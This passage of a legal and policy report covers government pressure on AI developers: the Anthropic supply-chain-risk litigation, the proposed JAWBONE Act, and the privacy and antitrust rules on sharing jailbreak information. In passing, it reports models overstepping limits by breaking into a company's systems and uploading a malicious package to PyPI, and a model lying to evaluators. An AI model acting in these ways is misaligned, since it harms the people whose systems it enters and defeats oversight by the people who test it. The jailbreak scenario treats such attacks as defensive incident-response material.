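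Lin interpreted § 3252 as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code, but not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he named none in his letters to six committees. Department rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it instead. Lin also found that the department had violated due process, because it gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and showed no urgency that would excuse this.

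Lin ruled for Anthropic only in part, rejecting its claim that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

### The appeals court's opposite answer

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

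On September 25 Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which he accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was a serious action against the company, but found no causal link between the two. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic rejected a term the department considered essential. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults were weak evidence of whether the action was lawful, and that even Hegseth's post was mainly about the contract.

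The majority also read the 2018 law broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department could not use old versions forever. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer had said at oral argument that the department could simply stop buying Claude, which would do less damage to the company's reputation. The majority thought Hegseth could choose a clean break instead of slowly investigating how each contractor used the model.

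The majority accepted that the department had needed to move quickly and that due process allowed it to hear Anthropic afterwards. The department had sent its supporting materials on March 19 and rejected the company's response on June 3. If a contract dispute that had lasted months was urgent enough to postpone a hearing, a model incident almost certainly would be.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she would have limited it to deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, she did not reach the First Amendment claim. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's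 words indicated a different kind of threat.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. He was also reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain, while she was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by government contractors. Anthropic's refusal plausibly explains the exclusion, since customers often stop buying when they can't get the terms they want, but it does not explain why the federal housing regulator also had to give up Claude.

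The courts disagree about how to read the evidence of motive. Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same statement, so we can't tell from the timing which provoked the government. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it favours Anthropic, because he cited the company's conduct in the press as one reason for treating it as a greater risk.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Unless the full court also reverses the ruling in this case, the § 4713 designation remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California.

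### What a developer can safely refuse

Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a developer that refuses an official's request and publicly explains why has a weak claim if it is punished, because the government can attribute the punishment to the refusal rather than to its public statements. A company that complies and then criticises the officials has a stronger claim, because they have no refusal to blame. Anthropic did this after the Fable 5 directive, and OpenAI did it when it announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

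The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also affect ordinary safety work. A developer might close a jailbreak by training its next model to refuse certain hacking tasks that the department wants it to perform. That would change how the product works and deny the department a function. The department would still have to find a significant national security risk, but it would not have to show that the developer meant harm. This extends the ruling to facts the court did not consider, though Henderson's objection suggests she saw the same problem.

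A developer may also have to deal with the same people again. For example, Michael got the job in October of designing the White House's incident-reporting process, and companies that report through it will remember that he once counted Anthropic's press statements as a security risk.

### Why most victims of informal pressure have no remedy

Anthropic waited 27 days for its first relief, even though the measures it challenged were formal and public, and Judge Lin delayed that order for another seven days. Most pressure during a model incident would come through calls and messages, and a plaintiff who challenged those would have trouble winning money or an injunction.

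Damages claims against federal officials for violating the Constitution are largely unavailable, and no general statute authorizes them. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed such a suit over an illegal search, but it has refused to extend that ruling to new situations since 1980. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper complained about a Border Patrol agent, who then allegedly prompted a tax audit of him. All nine justices agreed that his First Amendment retaliation claim could not proceed. A developer would face the same obstacle if an official threatened its export licence in a telephone call.

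State officials are easier to sue because Section 1983, an 1871 civil rights statute, allows damages against them. But they can claim qualified immunity, as Maria Vullo did successfully in 2025. The Second Circuit accepted that officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing speech, but found that cases had not clearly established by 2018 that this rule covered pressure on insurers, whose business is not expressive.

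An AI developer is more like a bookseller than an insurer is, which should help a plaintiff. However, courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. A state attorney general who pressed a developer to change its model's answers could argue that no reasonable official would have known the First Amendment protected those answers. That defence might succeed even if the court ruled that the answers were protected.

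Immunity does not block an injunction, but an injunction requires a real prospect of future harm. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not show one, and a single emergency call rarely creates one. Anthropic met the requirement because the government was still defending its measures and would not agree to an order against them.

The court review a company can get also depends on how officials punish it. Anthropic won in California partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which let Lin examine whether Hegseth had followed the statute and given honest reasons. If officials punished a company with an export control letter, it could not get that kind of review.

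### The JAWBONE Act

In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue federal agencies and officials for jawboning. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *The JAWBONE Act*, gives three reasons for the bill. Companies are reluctant to accuse the government, so plaintiffs struggle to prove that pressure caused a removal. Injunctions become useless once an official leaves office. Communications between the government and companies are often secret, so people may never learn that the government was involved.

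The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* covers broadcasters, online services and providers of AI systems. It would make it illegal for an official to coerce a provider, or try to, in order to make it take a "content action". An official could also be liable if a reasonable person would understand that to be the purpose. To coerce means to take "a harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", to threaten one, or to imply that one is possible.

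For an AI system, a content action includes adding, altering or removing information that the system generates or provides. It also includes limiting interaction with the system by a person who creates or develops information online. The bill defines "information" as lawful expression that the First Amendment protects, so the dispute over whether a model's output is speech would continue if the bill became law. If courts decided that the output is not speech, much of the bill's protection for it would disappear.

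A request to remove a lawful answer is clearly covered if the answer is protected. A request to suspend a whole model probably is too, since suspension removes every answer the model would have given. Coverage is less certain for a demand to tighten a developer's usage rules, because the definition for online services includes changes to moderation policies but the one for AI systems does not. A plaintiff could argue that a chatbot on a website is also an online service.

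There are three exceptions. The first covers actions taken in a lawful investigation or to enforce federal or state law, if they do not violate the First Amendment. The second covers actions or threats that a warrant authorises. The third lets officials give directions about their own official use of a system, as when an agency configures the chatbot its staff use. The government must prove that an exception applies.

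A successful plaintiff could recover compensatory damages and legal fees, but not punitive damages, and a judge could issue an injunction. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The Justice Department would defend an accused employee who asked, and the government would pay any award unless the employee had acted in a "willful and wanton" way. An official could not escape liability by claiming to have believed the speech was unprotected. That rule does not clearly abolish qualified immunity, which depends on what a reasonable official would have known. But qualified immunity protects only individuals, and a plaintiff could also sue the agency.

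The bill would also help plaintiffs obtain evidence early. If the government asked a judge to dismiss a case for lack of standing or for failing to state a valid claim, the judge could allow 30 days of limited discovery and extend it once by up to 30 more. The *Murthy* plaintiffs got extensive discovery, but most people who suspect government pressure have no internal messages to cite in their complaint.

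### How the bill would treat an urgent call

None of the exceptions mentions emergencies. Suppose an official calls a developer because a jailbreak is making its model write working attacks on hospital software. The bill lists eight factors for deciding whether the official coerced the company, but does not specify their weights.

| Factor in the bill | The call about the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Word choice and tone | The danger can explain urgent wording |
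| Federal authority over the recipient | Little if CAISI calls; a great deal if the export control bureau does |
| Mention of adverse consequences | Harmful to the official's case if the caller raises licences or contracts |
| Private or public communication | Private, because publicity could spread the technique |
| Disclaimer of legal force | The caller can give one in a sentence |
| Useful factual statement | The technique, and any evidence that attackers are using it |
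| Purpose of aiding compliance with existing law | Clear if an attack is under way; doubtful if nobody has used the technique |
| Recipient acted against its own policies | Usually not, because the developer already forbids such output |

The bill's list includes three of the Supreme Court's four factors from *Vullo*. It omits the fourth, whether the recipient perceived a threat. That omission would help users whose developer insists that it acted freely.

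An official who explains the attack and asks the developer for help needs no emergency exception, because the call is not coercive. The official is also asking the developer to block assistance with a specific crime, which the First Amendment generally does not protect. The legal risk rises if the official asks the developer to block every question about software flaws, since many of the answers would be lawful.

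The lack of an exception matters when an official does threaten the company. The FBI can point to a criminal investigation if the model has already broken into a hospital's computers, but if the only evidence is a reported bypass, the official needs some other law to enforce. The Commerce Department could cite the export control statute, but a plaintiff would answer that a letter creating a new licence requirement does not enforce an existing one. The plaintiff could also note that the exception for warrants mentions threats, while the one for law enforcement mentions only "an action". The government could reasonably reply that the bill elsewhere treats a coercive message as a kind of action.

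A broad emergency exception would probably do more harm than good. Officials could call almost any serious jailbreak an emergency, just as Rhode Island's commission would have called juvenile crime one. But officials who fear being sued personally might hesitate even when they have no reason to, as the State Department did after the 2023 injunction in the *Missouri* case. Stating explicitly in the bill that officials may share facts and ask for help in an emergency would reduce that risk without permitting threats.

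### The public log

The bill would require agencies to record their communications with AI providers about actual or potential expression on the providers' systems. Agencies would send new records to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy at least every 120 days. The office would publish a searchable summary of each record on a website and identify any request for a content action. Companies could use the same website to complain about an official. The office would have to forward a valid complaint within 15 days to the agency's inspector general and the leaders of two congressional committees, who would also get access to the unredacted records.

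This would not slow an urgent call, because the paperwork comes later. If courts treated access to the model as a matter of expression, it could have answered some of the questions about GPT-5.6, such as whether officials approved customers or only commented on a list. However, the White House office that would publish the summaries was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit that release, so it would have a conflict of interest in summarizing its own requests.

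The log would exclude classified material and communications that fall under the three exceptions. The office could also redact anything exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Those limits should keep many technical details private, but they also mean that an agency would not have to log its exchanges about a dangerous model if it classified them. Much of the NSA's contact with developers over cryptography might never appear in the log.

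### Would it work?

The bill's strongest feature is that it would penalize threats that officials can now make without consequence. It would apply even if the company ignored the threat, which fits Genevieve Lakier's strict reading of *Vullo*. But Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement of standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a statutory right to sue does not replace a concrete injury. A user whose access never changed would probably lose, while a developer that spent money responding to a failed threat would have a better claim.

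The definition of coercion is also very broad. Officials routinely take "unfavorable" actions, such as declining to renew a contract, and a disappointed company could allege that the real purpose was to change its model's answers. Weak claims would eventually fail the purpose requirement, but perhaps only after discovery. The bill would not apply to state officials, so it would not have covered Missouri's letters about how chatbots ranked Donald Trump.

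Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows another limit of the bill. The department wanted fewer contractual restrictions on its own use of Claude, and the bill exempts directions about official use. Hegseth's boycott went well beyond such directions, but Anthropic would still have had to show that he was trying to change what Claude told people. Because the bill targets censorship, a company that officials punish for criticising them would still rely mostly on the retaliation test.

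The Senate referred the bill to committee. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

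## What companies may share with the government and with each other

A company that wants to help officials can still break the law by sharing certain data with the wrong people. During a model incident, a developer may have a working attack, its users' private conversations and evidence that the same flaw affects a rival's model. Congress passed the relevant cybersecurity, privacy and antitrust laws years before ChatGPT appeared, and they treat these three kinds of information differently.

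### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies share certain technical facts about cyberattacks with the federal government and with each other, even if another law would forbid it. People often call the act CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA.

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information needed to describe or identify things like a software vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, an attacker's remote control of a machine, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure, such as a rule for spotting malicious traffic, detects, prevents or mitigates a threat. It can't damage or break into other people's systems without their consent.

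Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. For example, it must remove the names of patients in a stolen file but can keep the attacker's internet address.

In return, nobody can sue the company for sharing that follows the Act. The shared material is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws, and the company keeps its trade secret rights. Competitors do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators, defensive measures or help against a threat.

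The immunity from lawsuits has gaps that matter to AI developers. For reports to the government, it generally applies only if the company uses the channel that the Department of Homeland Security runs through CISA. A developer that calls the NSA or CAISI instead may lawfully share the same facts, but without immunity. The immunity also covers only the sharing, so the company that Claude Opus 4.7 broke into could still sue Anthropic over the break-in.

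Officials may not use what they receive under the Act to regulate a company's lawful activities, though they may use it to inform cybersecurity rules. If Amazon had reported its Fable 5 jailbreak under the Act, Anthropic could have argued that the Commerce Department had no right to base an export control on the report. That argument is untested, and the department might have relied on the exception for cybersecurity rules. Still, the limit gives a developer that is nervous about reporting a flaw a reason to report it under the Act.

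Nothing in the Act allows an agency to require a company to share information. Nor does it allow an agency to make sharing a condition of a federal contract or of access to the government's own threat data. The White House task force therefore could not have based its October demand for incident reports from developers on the 2015 Act, though duties under other laws still apply.

### A law that keeps expiring

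The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11. It first expired on September 30, 2025. On November 12, Congress revived it through January 30, 2026, without changing any other provision, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). On February 3, President Trump signed an extension to September 30, 2026, retroactive to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a further stopgap moved the date to December 11. On December 8, the House introduced a spending bill that would keep the government open through March 19 and extend the Act again, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

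Congress has not agreed on a longer renewal of the Act because of a dispute over jawboning, or government pressure on speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, refuses to allow a longer renewal without an amendment against such pressure. Paul says he wants to stop officials from sending the FBI to threaten Twitter or Facebook. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the Act with the cybersecurity agency that has the same initials, CISA.

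It is hard to tell how much damage the lapses have done. Cybersecurity Dive reported that after the first one, officials and industry executives feared the government was receiving less information. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

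Sharing during a lapse is still legal in itself, but the company loses its immunity and the statute's override of other laws, so its lawyers must check each disclosure against privacy and antitrust rules. Anything it shared before the lapse stays protected. Congress made the February renewal retroactive, but a company deciding what to share during another lapse can't count on that happening again.

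### Whether a jailbreak fits the definitions

Whether a jailbreak counts as a method of defeating a security control under the Act depends largely on what it unlocks. For example, a prompt might get past a classifier that blocks requests for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The Act defines a security control as one that guards an information system or its data against unauthorised interference, and does not require the control to be on the system it protects. The classifier helps protect the computers of hospitals and banks, so the prompt is plausibly a method of defeating a security control.

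The first reading follows the text more closely, but a sceptical judge might reply that Congress had passwords and firewalls in mind, and that getting a model to answer a question does not amount to breaking into it. If the model wrote working ransomware, the developer could also share the ransomware itself as an indicator, even if a court decided that the prompt did not qualify as one.

A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon fits the Act badly, because the filter it defeats protects people rather than computers. The Act therefore helps least with some of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Fraud that involves no malicious software also fits badly, and Anthropic excludes it from its cyber classifiers.

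The U.S. Code's definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Someone who tricks a model into writing an insulting poem has probably only broken the developer's rules. Distillation is harder to classify, because a rival laboratory may only ask ordinary questions through paid accounts. The developer would have a much stronger case for calling distillation a cybersecurity threat if the rival used stolen passwords.

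Daniel sees a good argument that the Act's definitions already cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he wants Congress to add distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reads the Act more narrowly and says it does not cover current AI security risks. That overstates the gap for jailbreaks that help people hack, but it is fair for most of the other risks.

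Parts of a pattern of misuse can be indicators even if the whole pattern is not. Suppose an account asks a model to scan a water company's network, then to write code that connects to a particular server. The scans, the code and the server's address all help identify an attack. The developer should leave out a note that the customer holds extreme political opinions, because it doesn't help identify the attack.

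Evidence of a misbehaving model fits the Act's definitions well when the model has entered a real system, since they do not require a human attacker. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the package's name and code were the sort of facts security companies exchange every day. It is less certain that the transcript of the model's reasoning would qualify, because an indicator must be necessary to describe or identify the threat. A test result showing that a model lies to its evaluators would probably fall outside the Act if no computer system was at risk.

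### User conversations

The evidence in a misuse case is often a private conversation. The Stored Communications Act, part of a 1986 privacy law, limits when companies that carry or store messages for the public may disclose them voluntarily. A company covered by the law needs an exception to give the contents of a message to anyone else. It may give records, such as a customer's name or internet address, to another private company without an exception, but it needs one to give them to the government.

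In an incident, the most important exception is for emergencies. A provider may give a government body contents or records if it believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An attack on a hospital's systems would usually qualify, while one that only steals money from a bank would not. A newly discovered jailbreak would be a doubtful case unless someone seemed about to use it to hurt people.

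The exception allows a company to disclose but does not let an official demand disclosure. It covers only communications that relate to the emergency, so it does not justify handing over a customer's whole history. Companies should ask officials for facts about the emergency before relying on the exception. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had sent telephone companies more than 700 letters citing urgent circumstances, sometimes when no emergency existed.

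It is uncertain whether the 1986 law covers chatbots. People use Gmail to reach someone else, but a person who types a question to Claude is in a sense writing to Anthropic's own computers. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal judge in California rejected the argument that Amazon provided an electronic communication service just because customers sent it messages. A developer that is the intended recipient of a conversation can also consent to disclosing it.

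A user has a better argument that a chatbot is a "remote computing service", the law's term for a business that stores or processes data for the public. But that part of the law protects contents only if the provider holds them solely for storage or processing and has no authority to read them to provide other services. It may not protect conversations that a developer uses to train new models. A business customer whose contract forbids training would have a stronger claim to protection than someone using a free account.

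Developers would be wise to assume the law applies, because a user who proves a violation can recover damages and legal fees. State privacy laws and a developer's own promises to its users may also restrict disclosure. The 2015 Act overrides these limits for cyber threat indicators, so a lapse in the Act matters most when the evidence comes from a conversation.

### When a company searches for the government

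The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it restrains only the government. A developer therefore doesn't need a warrant to read its own users' conversations to catch hackers, though other laws still apply. If it reads them on the government's behalf, a court may treat it as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search. Otherwise officials could avoid getting a warrant by asking a company to do the search.

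A company's search can count as a government search even if the government didn't order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to give some workers breath and urine tests. The Supreme Court treated the tests as government searches because the rules had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that officials wanted the results. It upheld the tests as reasonable.

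*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how this can affect an organisation that passes reports from companies to the police. AOL's software matched an image attached to an email with a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, wrote that the centre was a government entity or at least the government's agent, partly because Congress had given it special law enforcement duties. By opening the email, the analyst had searched further than AOL. A semi-official clearing house for AI incidents could face the same problem if it received users' conversations.

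Courts have been more willing to treat technology companies as private searchers. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo had investigated accounts linked to child abuse in the Philippines and stayed in touch with law enforcement. The Ninth Circuit found that Yahoo had its own business reasons for investigating. Federal law required the company to report the abuse it found, but not to search for it.

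By that reasoning, a developer that searches for everyone who used a jailbreak, to fix its model and close their accounts, is probably acting for itself, even if the FBI welcomes the search. An official who supplies a list of people and asks what they have been discussing with a chatbot is much closer to ordering a search. Judges often consider whether officials knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or serve its own purposes. A company's record of why it began the search, written before any official contacted it, would be useful evidence.

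Appeals courts disagree about which files officials may open without a warrant after a company sends them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched the defendant's files to images its staff had seen before, but nobody at Google had looked at the files themselves. The Ninth Circuit held that an agent needed a warrant to view them. The Sixth Circuit had allowed a similar search a year earlier, because a match of that kind is almost certain to be right. An AI classifier that flags a conversation as dangerous is much less reliable. An employee should therefore read each flagged conversation before the company sends it, and tell the agency which ones staff have read.

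These cases assume that users have a constitutional right to privacy in their chats. They probably do, by analogy with email, although terms of service could weaken the claim. In an emergency, officials may search without a warrant if there is no time to get one.

### Warning a competitor

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a rival may need the warning more than any agency does. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harms and benefits to competition.

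A technical warning carries little risk under antitrust law because each company still sets its own prices and decides when to release its models. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. Just Security notes that such a statement does not bind private plaintiffs or states. Congress added the statutory exemption in 2015.

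There is less official guidance on warnings outside the 2015 Act since the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the agencies began asking in February what new guidance to offer, and took comments until April 24. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that state attorneys general wanted clearer guidance but opposed fixed safe harbours for sharing information.

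The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, has built a private channel for these warnings. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) counts jailbreaks as vulnerabilities and lists chemical and biological weapons among the dangerous capabilities, so the agreement covers some material that the 2015 Act probably does not.

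Recipients may use the information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. This restriction considerably reduces the antitrust risk, because a member may not use a rival's warning to plan its own products. Members have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

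However, the agreement is private and can't give anyone immunity from a lawsuit. Neither SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, nor any start-up is a member. In May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with the government. Its director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls, and on when officials might have to publish what a company tells them voluntarily (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

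The Forum's members have been more cautious than the law probably requires. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three of them were sharing information to detect distillation. But according to Just Security, Meserole said that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter it. The same essay says that in-house lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts directly, and that official advice on a proposed arrangement often takes months. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both accounts can be right, because a company's lawyers may be unwilling to approve a warning within the hour even when the law allows the company to send it.

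### Agreeing to delay a release

Competitors take a far greater legal risk if they agree that none of them will release a model until a flaw is fixed. Such an agreement limits what customers can buy, and a court might treat it as automatically illegal. Good motives are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

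An official's informal request doesn't make an illegal agreement between companies legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to raise gasoline prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant antitrust immunity that way. So an official who asks three developers on a conference call to switch off their models together may be asking them to break the law.

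The official can avoid this by speaking to each company separately and letting each decide alone. If the NSA asked three companies to pause their cryptography research, as Reuters reported, and each independently decided to comply, that would not be a conspiracy. The risk returns if the official relays promises between them, for instance by telling each company that it need only pause if the other two do.

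After several chief executives backed a slowdown in September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Antitrust law does not punish lobbying, so companies may jointly ask the government for a law that slows everyone down. The plaintiffs would therefore need evidence that the companies had agreed with each other to slow their own development.

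AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

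A narrower bill, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July with two House members, would protect joint delays that address listed security risks. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first, and prove in court that they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. People who had drafted an earlier proposal defended the bill in Just Security. They believe these conditions make abuse highly unlikely. The conditions are strict, but a delay that reduces a real danger can also protect the market leader from a new rival, and judges would have trouble separating the two motives.

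Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competing companies if it finds a direct threat to the national defence. Federal officials run the meetings and keep records, and the antitrust agencies receive notice. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims.

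Section 708 does not expire with many of the Act's other powers, so officials could use it for AI without waiting for Congress. But making an agreement under it is slow. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement on medical supplies for the COVID-19 pandemic took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. If officials want developers to hold back models together during an incident, they would have to negotiate the agreement and a plan for carrying it out well beforehand.

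### A bypass that works on three models

Suppose that on a Saturday morning, while the 2015 Act is in force, Lab A discovers that a customer has used a disguised role-play prompt to make its model write ransomware. Its engineers find that the prompt also works on Lab B's and Lab C's models. Lab A's logs contain the customer's name, payment details and 40 conversations. In one, the customer names a hospital and asks how to disable its backups that night, and several others are about his divorce.

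| Recipient | What Lab A can send | Main legal basis | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs B and C | The technique, a rewritten example and a way to detect it | The 2015 Act; the Forum's agreement if all three are members | The customer's identity, release dates and prices |
| The hospital | Signs of the attack and advice on blocking it | The 2015 Act | The customer's unrelated conversations |
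| CISA | The technique, the ransomware and any server addresses | The 2015 Act, with immunity if it uses the official channel | Personal details unrelated to the attack |
| The FBI | The customer's identity and the conversations about the hospital | The emergency exception | The divorce and other unrelated conversations |
| CAISI | The technique, so that it can test the models | The 2015 Act, but without immunity for a direct report | The customer's identity |

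Lab A should call the hospital and the FBI first, because patients may be in danger that night. It can send the technical details to CISA once those calls are under way. Any report it owes under a state law, or wants to make to the federal vulnerability clearinghouse, is separate.

It should send the working prompt to a few named security staff at Labs B and C, not to a large mailing list, because wider circulation makes it more likely that other attackers will obtain it. A rewritten example also avoids disclosing the customer's words where the companies don't need them.

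Lab B may ask whether Lab A will switch off its model. Lab A can describe the danger and a working fix, but it shouldn't negotiate a joint shutdown or a common date for returning to service. Each company can suspend its own model immediately without asking the others.

Later that day, an FBI agent asks Lab A for everything else the customer has written. Lab A should keep the remaining conversations and ask for a warrant before sharing them, unless it has reason to think they also concern the emergency. The agent can formally require Lab A to preserve them in the meantime. If Lab A has already decided to look for other customers who used the prompt, it can continue. If the agent gives Lab A the names of 12 people who have no known link to the prompt, it should decline to read their conversations without a warrant.

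If the same events happened after the 2015 Act lapsed, the disclosure to the FBI would hardly change, because it relies on the emergency exception in the 1986 law. Lab A could still warn its competitors about the technique, but it would lose the statutory protection against antitrust and privacy claims, so it would have more reason to write its own example of the prompt and to leave the customer's internet address out of the warning.

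## Standing arrangements and reporting duties

Lab A would lose less time on Saturday if it had agreed beforehand whom to call and what to send. By December 2026 the largest American developers had several such arrangements with the federal government, nearly all of them voluntary. The legal duties to report AI incidents came from the states and covered few events.

### The framework for testing models before release

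President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful models. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access, and the two can jointly choose which trusted partners get the model next. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 days.

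The clause on choosing partners gives officials a written basis for discussing a customer list, as they did with OpenAI over GPT-5.6. But the clause applies only to developers that agree to take part, and the order sets no penalty for declining.

Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, is weaker protection than it appears because, under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that thinks officials have turned the framework into a licence would have to sue under the Constitution or a statute. Just Security argued that the administration could not have lawfully created a permit scheme without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. That is probably true of a published rule, but judges can't stop an informal practice until somebody challenges it.

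The AI model evaluation framework was due by August 1. On August 4 officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House did not plan to publish it and would show it only to participating companies. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

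Twenty-eight groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president on September 9 to release the White House AI framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but asked for the standards, requirements and operational details. It also warned that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

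The government has a good reason to classify its benchmark of hacking ability, since the details could help an adversary. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Without a public text, a company outside the framework has nothing to cite if an official demands something the framework doesn't provide for, and users can't check whether officials followed their own rules.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

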